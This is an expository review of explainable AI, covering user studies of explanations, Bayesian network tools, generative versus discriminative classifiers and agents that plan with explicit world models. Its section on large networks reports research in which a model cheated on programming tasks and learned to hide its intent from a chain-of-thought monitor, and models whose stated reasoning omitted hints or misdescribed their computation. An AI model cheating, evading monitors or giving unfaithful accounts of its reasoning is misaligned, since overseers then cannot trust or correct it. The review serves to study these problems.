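Compared with no explanation, the display of actions and forces raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and prediction by about 0.9. The text summary did not raise trust but improved prediction by nearly 0.6, so a test that measured only trust would have missed its benefit. With five groups, there are ten comparisons for each measure. After a standard correction for that number, only the prediction gains from the two displays that included actions would remain significant.

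Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but a person can also predict accurately that a robot will fail. When the viewer has seen one success and one failure, it is unclear whether a trust rating of 82.6 is better than one of 71.7, because the right rating depends on how often the robot opens that bottle.

They conclude that the part of a system that increases trust the most need not be the part that contributes most to performance. In their results, the network mattered most for a bottle with a difficult lock, while the display of actions increased trust the most. This is plausible, but the difference in trust between the group that saw only actions and the group that saw only forces was not significant. It is safer to conclude that adding the forces to the display of named actions made almost no difference to these viewers, although the robot used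 both and the explanation was therefore more complete.

### Bayesian networks and the errors people make

Studies of the BARD system come closer to the pump model. *BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes software that helps a group build a Bayesian network and write a report based on it. The software includes short courses and a tool that drafts a verbal explanation of the network. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the work.

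Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a single-user version of the software on 59 people. Those with the software earned 48% of the marks on three reasoning problems, and those with a blank document and general advice earned 32%. The effect size, measured by Glass's Δ (the difference between the means divided by the control group's standard deviation), was 0.85 overall and 1.62 on the explicit probability questions. The software group had also trained for up to 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the others.

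In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb, Nyberg and colleagues assigned 256 people to work either in teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software.

| Problem | Marks, BARD teams | Marks, individuals | Glass's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 57% | 27% | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 47% | 23% | 2.2 (both parts) |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 62% | 18% | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 23% | 10% | 1.4 (both parts) |
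| Cyberattack, part 2 | 34% | 19% | |

The gap was widest in the second part of Kernel Error, which requires explaining away. The effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams with individuals, so some of the gain may come from working together. About half the participants dropped out. More importantly, the problems supplied the correct probabilities. The results show that people reason better when a network does the arithmetic, but not that they would notice if the network were wrong. Neither experiment tested the automatic explanations separately from the rest of the software.

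Without such help, people often fail to explain away. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, gave 37 people a story about three types of mosquito that transmit a fever. If a patient has the fever and a test then shows that a Mar mosquito bit her, the probability that a Reb mosquito also bit her falls from about 85% to 81%. Participants only had to say whether this probability would rise, fall or stay the same. In cases like this, 35% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and more than half thought the probability would stay the same.

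When the test instead ruled out one type of bite, the probability of the other rose by 16 points on average, and 66% answered correctly. Cruz and colleagues suggest that people notice only changes larger than about ten points. But in the conditions they based this on, the large changes were all increases and the small ones all decreases, so the direction of the change may matter too. In the pump model, vibration lowers the probability of a blocked filter by 36 points, which should be easier to notice.

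*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists two other common errors: drawing overly cautious conclusions and ignoring the independence that a network implies. Data in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) show the second error. People judged one effect of a cause more likely when another effect was present, even though they already knew whether the cause was present. Once a mechanic has confirmed that the pump's bearing is worn, the probability of low flow is 0.369 whether or not the pump vibrates. A user who expects the vibration to matter may think the program's correct answer is wrong.

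### Making a faithful explanation usable

A faithful explanation can therefore fail because it contains too many numbers, contradicts the user's intuition or draws attention from the pump to the model's reasons. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and asking users for their own estimate before they see the prediction. The pump program could replace its ledger with a contrastive answer: "The bearing is a more likely cause than the filter, because the pump is vibrating and a worn bearing can also lower the flow." The apartment, robot and BARD experiments did not test this form. Comparing two faults can also draw attention away from a third. If the answer added that the program considers only these two faults by name, the operator might think of the valve.

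Causal wording may help with unfamiliar arithmetic. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* cites an experiment by Krynski and Tenenbaum on mammograms. Telling people that harmless cysts can cause false alarms raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 42%. Later studies by Hayes and colleagues found that causal information sometimes made errors smaller but did not guarantee correct answers.

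Explanations can also use counts instead of probabilities. For example, of 1,000 pumps, about 21 have both low flow and vibration, and about 17 of those have a worn bearing. But *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* cites a finding that many people who failed on problems stated as counts had converted the counts into probabilities.

Training is the best-supported remedy here, although the BARD experiments tested it only together with the software. A few hours of training is reasonable for a technician who will use the program every day, but not for someone appealing against a single benefit decision.

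### A test for the pump program

Leaving the valve out of the model makes a good planted error because the error is large and an attentive technician can see its cause. The builder keeps the original four-variable model and gives participants a photograph of each pump that shows the position of its valve. For a pump with low flow, no vibration and a closed valve, the program gives a blocked filter a probability of 0.805, while a model that included the valve would give 0.11.

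1. **Groups.** Assign technicians at random to four groups that receive identical answers from the program. The comparison group sees the answer alone. The others also see the full ledger, a short contrastive explanation, or an explanation of the same length whose reasons played no part in the calculation. Including false reasons tests whether faithfulness itself matters, which DARPA's programme left open. Tell participants about them afterwards.
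2. **Decisions.** Show 20 pumps with low flow, in random order. Eight have a closed valve, close to the 41% that the true process produces. In the other 12, the program's leading fault is the real one, and half of these pumps do not vibrate, so that a lack of vibration doesn't reveal the error. Participants choose whether to clean the filter, replace the bearing or open the valve, and receive no feedback. Ask for their own diagnosis first only if the finished program will do so.
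3. **Predictions.** Remove the explanations and ask what the program will report for new pumps. One question should ask what happens to the probability of a blocked filter when a pump with low flow starts to vibrate. Another should show a closed valve, low flow and no vibration. The right prediction is that the program will still blame the filter.
4. **Ratings.** Ask about trust last, and report it separately.

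The main results are the share of the program's 12 correct answers that each group follows and the share of its eight wrong answers that each group rejects, blaming the valve instead. A technician who always accepts the program's answer follows all 12 correct answers and rejects none of the wrong ones. A technician who opens the closed valves and also predicts that the program will blame the filter understands both the pump and the program.

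To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, about the size of the harm in the fourth apartment experiment, the builder needs roughly 130 people in each group. With 30 in each, as in the robot experiment, the difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to give the same chance. A company with 60 technicians should therefore compare only two groups, one that sees the answer alone and one that also sees the explanation the company intends to use. It should decide beforehand what would count as failure. If technicians who see the ledger overrule fewer wrong answers than those who don't, the program should hide the ledger until someone asks for it, even if technicians rate it highly.

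## Accuracy, robustness and cost against discriminative networks

A neural network might diagnose more pumps correctly than the pump program, even if a company's technicians work better with the program's explanations. The two differ in whether people can read the model and, separately, in whether it models how the data arise or only the answer. Most of the theory concerns the second difference, and it starts with two models that are both simple enough to read.

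### Few examples or many

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier that treats the features as independent once the class is known. Training it only requires counting how often each feature occurs in each class. Logistic regression is discriminative. It gives each feature xᵢ a weight βᵢ and calculates

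p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ − Σ βᵢ xᵢ))

where θ is a constant. With true-or-false features, the log-odds from naive Bayes are also a weighted sum of the features. Both methods therefore choose from the same set of decision boundaries, and they differ only in how they set the weights.

With unlimited data, logistic regression fitted to make as few errors as possible finds the best boundary either model can represent, so naive Bayes can't beat it and usually does worse. Suppose the pump has a second vibration sensor that always agrees with the first. Vibration is 18 times as likely with a worn bearing as without one, so one report raises the probability of wear from 5% to 48.6%. Naive Bayes treats the second report as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 18 again, which gives 94.5%. More data can't correct this, because each sensor's estimated probabilities are right and the mistake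 is in multiplying them as if the reports were independent. Logistic regression would learn to divide the weight of one report between the two sensors.

However, naive Bayes gets close to its own limit much sooner. With n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n. This is because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, and the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. To get every probability within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires about 2,260 examples of each class for 1,000 features and about 3,640 for a million.

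The logarithmic rate requires that neither class is very rare and that no feature is almost always present or absent within a class. The log-odds must also seldom be close to zero, where small errors in the probabilities would change the answer. Ng and Jordan show that this last condition holds if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features are not too dependent on each other. In their experiments on 15 datasets, naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as more were added. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

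The speed comes from the independence assumption more than from modelling the data. In 1975 Bradley Efron found only a slight difference in efficiency between logistic regression and a generative classifier that also estimates how every pair of features varies together. Ng and Jordan point out that such a classifier needs at least as many examples as features to estimate those relationships. They add that their analysis extends to Bayesian networks with a fixed diagram and a limited number of arrows into each variable. An expert can therefore reduce the data needed by correctly leaving out an arrow, but a wrong omission lowers the highest accuracy the model can reach.

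Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theorem to more than two classes and proved the same rates. The original proof unrealistically assumed that logistic regression minimises the number of errors directly, whereas theirs uses the loss function that people use in practice. They then trained both classifiers on features that pretrained vision networks extract from images. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting, but a method that converges quickly can still trail throughout if its limit is poor enough. Naive Bayes led at first and fell behind later only when the networks had been pretrained with labels.

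*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that naive Bayes should win only when samples are small. In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues found that network size also matters for modern text classifiers, after training transformers from scratch on nine datasets in 2,835 runs. With one layer, the discriminative network was the best choice and the generative ones never had a useful lead. With six layers, a generative text-diffusion model won on small samples and lost on large ones, as the rule predicts. With twelve layers, generative models again won on small samples, but a network that fills in missing words, including the label, won on large ones. Kasa and colleagues class this network as "pseudo-generative". They also note that Xue and Titterington disputed the original findings behind the rule in 2008.

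Generative classifiers' advantage on small samples may matter little in practice. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a generative classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 training examples per class, it beat BERT and similar pretrained networks on four of five datasets. On the best-known dataset, which has three possible answers, it scored 50.6%, against 49.3% for the best pretrained network. With all the training data, it scored 82.2%, against 91.7% for the pretrained network. Current language models can do this task from an instruction alone, so few developers would now choose either kind of classifier.

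### Shortcuts and shifted data

A network that classifies birds may learn to recognise water instead of water birds. Water is then a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not everywhere. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers depend less on shortcuts than discriminative ones do.

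For text, the classifier is a language model trained on comments that each began with a special token for the class. To classify a new comment, the program runs the model once with each class token and picks the class that makes the comment most probable. For images, the classifier is a diffusion model, whose likelihood is too hard to compute exactly. The program instead adds noise to the photograph and has the network predict that noise given each class. It repeats this with many samples of noise and picks the class with the smallest average error.

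Li and colleagues compared these classifiers with standard discriminative training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network to find the examples that a second network should concentrate on. Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a first network fitted badly. DFR retrains a network on rebalanced data. None of the methods had information about the shortcut, so DFR could balance only the classes. They also chose all the settings by accuracy on familiar data, as a developer who could not foresee the shift would have to.

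Each of the five benchmarks has a test set that resembles the training data and a shifted one. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, the shifted set comes from a hospital that is not in the training data. For the others, the shifted score is the accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds photographed on land. The satellite images in FMoW's shifted set also come from later years than the training images.

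| Benchmark (shortcut) | Standard, familiar | Standard, shifted | Best of the three, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (hospital) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, satellite images (region) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
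| CivilComments, toxic comments (group mentioned) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the best score under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, but the size of the gain and the effect on familiar data varied a lot. On Waterbirds they greatly improved both the shifted and familiar scores. On CelebA they beat DFR by half a point on the worst group but trailed it by nearly three points on familiar data. On CivilComments they gained 8.1 points over standard training on the worst group but lost 10.8 points on familiar comments, a tradeoff that a website moderating comments might reasonably reject.

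Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the training objective. Once a discriminative network classifies a bird correctly from the background, its error on that photograph is nearly zero, so the photograph provides little further training signal. A generative model must still model the bird. Their measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation, since the training signal from ordinary examples soon vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. They also trained a single architecture with three different objectives. Training it to predict the label from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to predict the text as well, without conditioning on the label, gave 35.4%. Training it to predict the text from the label gave 61.4%.

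They also built an artificial problem to find out when the advantage disappears. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature, which truly indicates the class, comes from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. The shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the rest, where B is its size. Another 1,024 features are noise. They compared logistic regression with a generative method, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a normal distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance.

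With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone can classify almost every case. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. With so many noise features, logistic regression can fit most of a small training set with the shortcut and the exceptions with the noise. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

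The reversal can be calculated for unlimited data and B = 1. LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance. Raising σ from 0.15 to 0.6 cuts the core feature's weight from 88.9 to 5.6. The shortcut's weight stays at 4.4, because its mean difference is 1.6 and its variance is 0.36. The correct weight for the shortcut, which logistic regression would find, is log 9, or 2.2. LDA doubles it by treating the shortcut as normally distributed when it has only two values. This error matters only when the core feature is noisy. At σ = 0.6, when the shortcut points to the wrong class, LDA is right 63% of the time and logistic regression 84%. A generative classifier's robustness thus depends on whether its likelihoods are roughly right.

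The experiments on real data have several limits:

- **Size:** The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative image network, ResNet-50, has 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, but the largest, ResNet-152, has only about 60 million. On CivilComments the generative model was the smaller one, so size can't explain that result.
- **Pretraining:** Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch, whereas most developers would start from a pretrained network. Pretraining a discriminative network helped on CelebA but did not close the gap. The image classifiers also relied on a pretrained encoder to compress the photographs. With a simple encoder instead, the worst-group score on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, though the score on Camelyon17 rose.
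- **Cost:** A Waterbirds photograph takes 200 passes through the network, 100 for each class, where a discriminative network takes one. FMoW has 62 classes and needs more than 6,000. Li and colleagues call the present cost of inference "impractically high".

None of these results is evidence that explicit models are robust, or that robust models are explainable. The classifiers are deep networks, and the label is their only variable with a stated meaning. If a generative classifier correctly identifies a water bird on land, its likelihoods can show that "water bird" explains the pixels better than "land bird", but it has no variable for the beak or the background. Li and colleagues suggest inspecting the images that the model generates. During training on CelebA, for example, the model began to generate more blond men, which suggests that it had separated hair from gender. But they also point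 out that mixing the same unrelated images into every class's model would make the samples look quite different without changing any classification, because each class's likelihood rises by the same amount.

### Attacks and other damage

An adversarial example is an input altered, often invisibly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Generative classifiers seemed a natural defence. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog", the photograph should still be improbable as a picture of a dog, and the classifier could reject it.

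In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) tested classifiers built from variational autoencoders against adversarial attacks. These classifiers resisted attacks better than discriminative networks did, both on handwritten digits and on telling aeroplanes from frogs. Rejecting improbable inputs also caught many attacks, although in the main tests the attacker didn't know there was a detector. The image task was limited to two classes partly because the fully generative classifiers were right less than half the time on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, even without an attack. Combining the generative model with features from a discriminative network made the ten-class version more practical, and it withstood several attacks much better than the discriminative network did.

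*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) is more pessimistic. It proves that even a nearly optimal generative classifier can't guarantee the detection of adversarial inputs. In its experiments, robustness held for handwritten digits but broke down completely on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the problem to training by maximum likelihood. The Glow network discussed earlier needs about 10,600 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image, and knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. A network trained this way can therefore ignore the label completely and lose only 0.03% of its score.

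Later classifiers avoid some of this by training the classes against each other. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) trained one network for each CIFAR-10 class to distinguish its images from altered images of the other classes. The combined classifier correctly labeled 88.1% of clean images and 72.3% of attacked ones, compared with 90.8% and 70.2% for a discriminative network trained against attacks. The combined classifier's advantage grew with stronger attacks. However, using one network per class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

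Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, cite work that gives diffusion classifiers certified robustness, meaning a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the label. Their own classifier replaces diffusion with a model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, from coarse to fine. One pass gives the likelihood for a class, and the first 8% of the tokens are enough to discard most of the wrong classes. On 100 classes of photographs, its accuracy was within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's, with 1/89 of the computation. It didn't show the same robustness to shifted data as diffusion classifiers, so their robustness may come partly from diffusion rather than from generative classification.

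The same is true of random damage to text. Kasa and colleagues deleted words from the input until each twelve-layer network's score fell by 10%. This took deleting 54% of the tokens for the text-diffusion model, 51% for the discriminative network, and only 38% for the generative model that reads from left to right.

Chen and colleagues also explain each classification with a map of how much each token supports the label. This resembles the pump's ledger, since the contributions come from the likelihood that the classifier actually uses, but the entries are image patches instead of named causes. Barely visible noise also changed 69% of the tokens. Averaging over several noisy copies made the classification more accurate, but a map entry may refer to a token that a nearly identical photograph doesn't contain.

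### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Rudin's claim that readable models need not lose accuracy is most convincing for tables whose columns have clear meanings. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up one curve for each patient characteristic and a few for pairs of characteristics. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a collection of decision trees too large for anyone to read as a whole. In the curves, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. Doctors could see this shortcut and remove it, an ability they don't get from a classifier that merely happens to avoid shortcuts.

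The claim may weaken as networks for tables improve. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, beat the leading tree-based methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. They generated the tables from random causal models, so TabPFN is a form of amortised inference. A user gets the prediction but not the causal model behind it. A company has to measure how far TabPFN beats the best readable model on each dataset, which it can do in an afternoon.

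Caruana's model is readable but discriminative. An explicit generative model makes more assumptions, and a false assumption can reduce accuracy even on a small table. In the example of the pump with the missing valve, the original model gives a blocked filter a probability of 0.721 after low flow, when the right answer is 0.467. A logistic regression trained on enough inspection records would give 0.467, even without an input for the valve.

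It would give the right answer only while conditions stayed the same. If the company then made sure every valve was open, the right answer would become 0.721. As in the example of the clinic with more lung disease, an engineer whose explicit model includes the valve could correct the model by changing one number, whereas the regression would need new records. The explicit model is thus less accurate than the regression when it lacks a cause, but more useful when it contains the cause that changes.

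On photographs and ordinary text, generative models in which every variable has a stated meaning are less accurate than discriminative networks. Simple generative classifiers such as naive Bayes and LDA do badly on natural images, and even the deep ones that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested in 2019 were far behind discriminative networks. Diffusion models have since closed much of that gap, but they use more parameters without adding named variables. The exceptions are narrow problems where people know how the data arise, such as pen strokes or rigid objects on a table. No explicit model of open-ended language is nearly as accurate as a language model.

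For raw data, the practical comparison is therefore between a network alone and a network that supplies evidence to an explicit model. Only the second can lose accuracy by discarding details in the photograph or note that the explicit model has no variable for. If a technician writes "rattling, and someone has shut the valve", the pump model can use only "rattling", because it has no variable for someone shutting the valve.

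### What large networks offer as explanation

A developer who chooses the network alone no longer has to rely on saliency maps. Many language models write out their working as a chain of thought, which people can read and a second program can monitor for signs of misbehavior. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read the chain of thought caught a model cheating on programming tasks much more often than one that saw only the model's actions. But when they also trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without stating its intentions in the text.

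A useful chain of thought may still be an incomplete explanation. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are out of date, and a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model. A chain of thought is probably most reliable when a task is too long for the network to complete without writing down intermediate steps, because the later steps then depend on what it has written.

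Other researchers look inside the network. They train a second network to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of features, each active for a recognisable concept, and then trace how the features influence one another. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features computed the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer was the standard method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the computation the researchers traced.

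The tracing method comes closer to a faithful explanation, and researchers can test it by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the answer changes. But Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The traces also describe a substitute for part of the network, and people name the features only after training, by looking at examples of what activates them.

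### Choosing a design

An explicit model is the natural choice for the pump while the company has few inspection records and wants to know what a repair would do. If it had records of thousands of opened pumps and needed only a list of pumps to open next, logistic regression would probably be better and certainly cheaper. If most of the evidence were in photographs and notes, the company would need a network to read them, and the choice would depend on whether someone had to justify the diagnosis.

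Labour is often the largest cost of an explicit model. NET-VISA has been in development for more than 15 years, while a few lines of standard software can fit a logistic regression. Exact inference takes almost no computation for the pump but may be infeasible for a larger model, and a diffusion classifier needs a lot of computation for every answer.

| Design | Data | Available knowledge | Stakes | Labour | Computing cost |
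|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit generative model | Few cases, or conditions that will change in known ways | Experts know the causes and can estimate their rates | High, especially if users must choose a repair or contest a decision | High: experts define, check and maintain every variable | Low for small models, but can grow exponentially |
| Readable discriminative model | A table with hundreds or thousands of labelled rows | Experts know what the columns mean | High, if users need a prediction and its reasons but not the effect of an action | Low to moderate, mostly cleaning data | Negligible |
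| Discriminative deep network | Many labelled images or texts, or a suitable pretrained network | Little | Low, or errors that people catch cheaply | Moderate: labelling and testing | High to train, one pass per answer |
| Deep generative classifier | Labelled images or texts with suspected shortcuts | Little | Moderate, if shifted data are the main danger and nobody needs named causes | Moderate: testing on shifted data | At least one pass per class, and hundreds or thousands in all with diffusion |
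| Large language model with its chain of thought | Few or no labelled examples | Little, but someone must be able to check answers | Low, or high only with independent checks | Low to start, high to verify | High per answer |
| Network that reads, explicit model that decides | Raw inputs, with enough labelled cases to measure the network's errors | Experts know the causes behind the inputs | High, if someone must justify the decision | Highest: both parts and the link between them need testing | That of the network plus inference |

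## Making an agent predictable by having it plan with an explicit model

So far a person has decided what to do with the pump program's diagnosis. If the program orders the repair itself, it becomes an agent, and the company will want to know beforehand what it will order. The agent needs a world model, which describes how the environment changes and responds to actions, and a rule for choosing among actions. The causal pump model can serve as the world model because it gives the probability that each repair will restore the flow.

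### Predicting a repair

Suppose a pump has low flow and strong vibration, and the budget allows one repair. A new filter costs 50, a new bearing costs 400, and restoring the flow is worth 1,000. For each repair, the agent multiplies the probability of restoring the flow by 1,000 and subtracts the cost. It then picks the repair with the highest result.

| Action | Probability that the part is faulty | Probability of restoring the flow | Cost | Expected gain |
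|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the filter | 0.362 | 0.291 | 50 | 241 |
| Replace the bearing | 0.780 | 0.572 | 400 | 172 |
| Do nothing | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent replaces the filter, although the bearing is more than twice as likely to be faulty. An operator who saw only the diagnosis would probably expect it to replace the bearing.

If a cure is worth v, replacing the filter has an expected gain of 0.291v − 50, and replacing the bearing 0.572v − 400. The agent therefore does nothing when v is below about 172, replaces the filter when v is between about 172 and 1,245, and replaces the bearing above that. This is its whole policy for these readings, and the company can work it out before installing the agent. The company can also predict the effect of price changes. For example, when a cure is worth 1,000, the agent will switch from the filter to the bearing if the price of a bearing falls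 below 331.

A company that had trained a neural network to order repairs would have to find these thresholds by experiment. Tests at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 might show that the order changes between the last two values, but not exactly where, and they would not rule out further changes in between.

The probabilities of a cure depend on the assumption that each fault has its own lasting trigger. Without that assumption, the causal diagram allows a probability of up to 0.639 for the bearing, which would give a gain of 239. The lowest possible gain for the filter is 241, so the decision does not change, although the two bounds differ by only 2.

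A predictable agent can still choose the wrong action. If some pumps also have the closed valve that the model leaves out, a new filter restores the flow with probability 0.218 and gains 168, while opening the valve would gain 194 if it cost nothing. The agent will still replace the filter, as the company predicted, because its model doesn't include the valve.

### Active inference agents

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, associated with Karl Friston, in which an agent uses one generative model for both perception and planning. It scores a plan by adding two quantities:

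score = expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences + expected information gain

The designer writes the preferences as probabilities, assigning high probabilities to the outcomes the agent should bring about. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn.

Including information gain in the score can be useful. Suppose the pump agent could inspect the bearing before choosing a repair. If the bearing is worn, replacing it gains 333. If it is sound, replacing the filter gains 747. The average gain is 424, which is 183 more than the agent can expect without inspecting, so the inspection is worth up to 183. But if there are no spare bearings, the agent will replace the filter whatever it finds, and the inspection is worth nothing. The information gain is 0.53 nats (units of natural logarithm) in both cases. An active inference agent may therefore pay for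 an inspection that can't affect its decision, and how much it will pay depends on how the designer scaled the preferences.

*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent of this type that explains itself. Its generative model has labelled variables, so an auditor can read the agent's beliefs directly. Higher levels of the model use the lower levels' conclusions as data, which lets the agent draw conclusions about its own reasoning. A language model then puts these conclusions into words.

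This proposal includes no experiment. The self-report could also undermine the design's main advantage, because the agent can wrongly infer why it acted and the language model may add further mistakes. A log of the probabilities and scores the agent actually used would be a safer basis for the explanation.

*AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES, describes a working active inference agent that learns simple video games from the screen. On each frame, the agent does the following:

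1. It groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a size.
2. It assigns each object to a type by its colour and shape.
3. It predicts each object's movement using one of a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing.
4. It predicts which pattern comes next, and whether a reward will follow, from the action, the type of object and the distance to the nearest other object.
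5. It simulates many sequences of actions and picks one by the active inference score.

The agent adds a new pattern or type when the existing ones explain an observation badly, and it regularly merges the clusters it uses in step 4. In the tests, it had 10,000 steps to learn each game. It was compared with BBF, a neural network that learns which actions lead to reward without predicting the environment, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model.

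| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

These are average total rewards over ten runs. AXIOM had the highest average on six games, by a wide margin on Gold and Hunt. Its lead over DreamerV3 on Impact is small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM had the lowest average on Cross and Drive, although the paper claims that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game.

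The information gain in the score did not help much. AXIOM had a higher average without it on eight of the ten games, and its total on Cross rose from −68 to −7. Merging clusters mattered far more on some games. Without merging, the total on Gold fell from 190 to 45.

AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. However, its developers designed the games for this comparison, using single-coloured shapes. With more training, both competing models improve on games where they initially did no better than chance. The developers also built in assumptions about objects by hand, and they list Atari games and Minecraft as future work.

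A user can read the positions and colours in AXIOM's simulated futures and see on a plot where it predicts a penalty. Because these variables have stated meanings, people can also use them to fix problems. When the experimenters changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved. Setting it beforehand to identify objects by shape alone restored its performance. But AXIOM learns its movement patterns without labels. Its inference also treats many unknowns as independent, an approximation that can make "if not this, then that" explanations wrong. The evidence that AXIOM is interpretable consists of plots and does not include a test of whether people can predict its next move.

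### Rules written as code

For a board game, the rules are the world model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules of ten games as Python programs. This resembles using a language model to propose scientific models, but here a planner uses the programs to choose moves.

The language model received a description of each game and records of five games. It wrote a program with functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the end of the game and the score. The system tested the program against every recorded move and sent any errors back to the language model to fix. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planner, then chose each move by using the program to simulate 1,000 continuations, concentrating on the promising ones.

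In card games, the planner also has to estimate the hidden cards, so the language model wrote a function that proposes a history of the game, including those cards. The system replays the history and checks that it produces what the player saw. If it does, the proposed cards are possible, but the function may still propose some hands too often or too rarely.

Lehrach and colleagues compared this agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The agent did as well or better in nine of the ten games, four of which were invented for the test, and worse in Hand of War, one of the new card games. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as a planner given the true rules. Gin rummy was too complicated for the method. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still predicted only about three quarters of test moves correctly. The agent still beat Gemini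 at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini often failed to make a valid move. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, so current language models may play much better without a planner.

An agent's policy can be hard to read even when the rules it plans with are easy to read. For example, few people who know the rules of chess can predict a chess program's next move. The pump agent's policy fits in one sentence because the agent has three actions and looks one step ahead, while a game planner's choice depends on thousands of simulated moves. An observer can predict that the planner will obey the rules in its program and try to win, but has to run the planner with the same random numbers to predict its exact move.

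### Learned neural world models

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 systems, many of which learn the world model with a neural network. Like the pump model, such a network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, but the state is usually a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. DreamerV3 learns which actions earn reward by practising in sequences that its network generates. Chu and colleagues note that this approach can match or beat networks without a world model on Atari games, control tasks and Minecraft, which go beyond the tasks AXIOM has been tested on.

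A developer can turn DreamerV3's imagined states into pictures to see what it predicts. But the pictures don't show which cause led to the prediction, and the developer can't change a cause by editing one labelled number. Even pictures may not be possible with other networks, such as MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. Its internal states are trained only to predict rewards, good moves and who is winning, so they needn't contain enough information to redraw the board.

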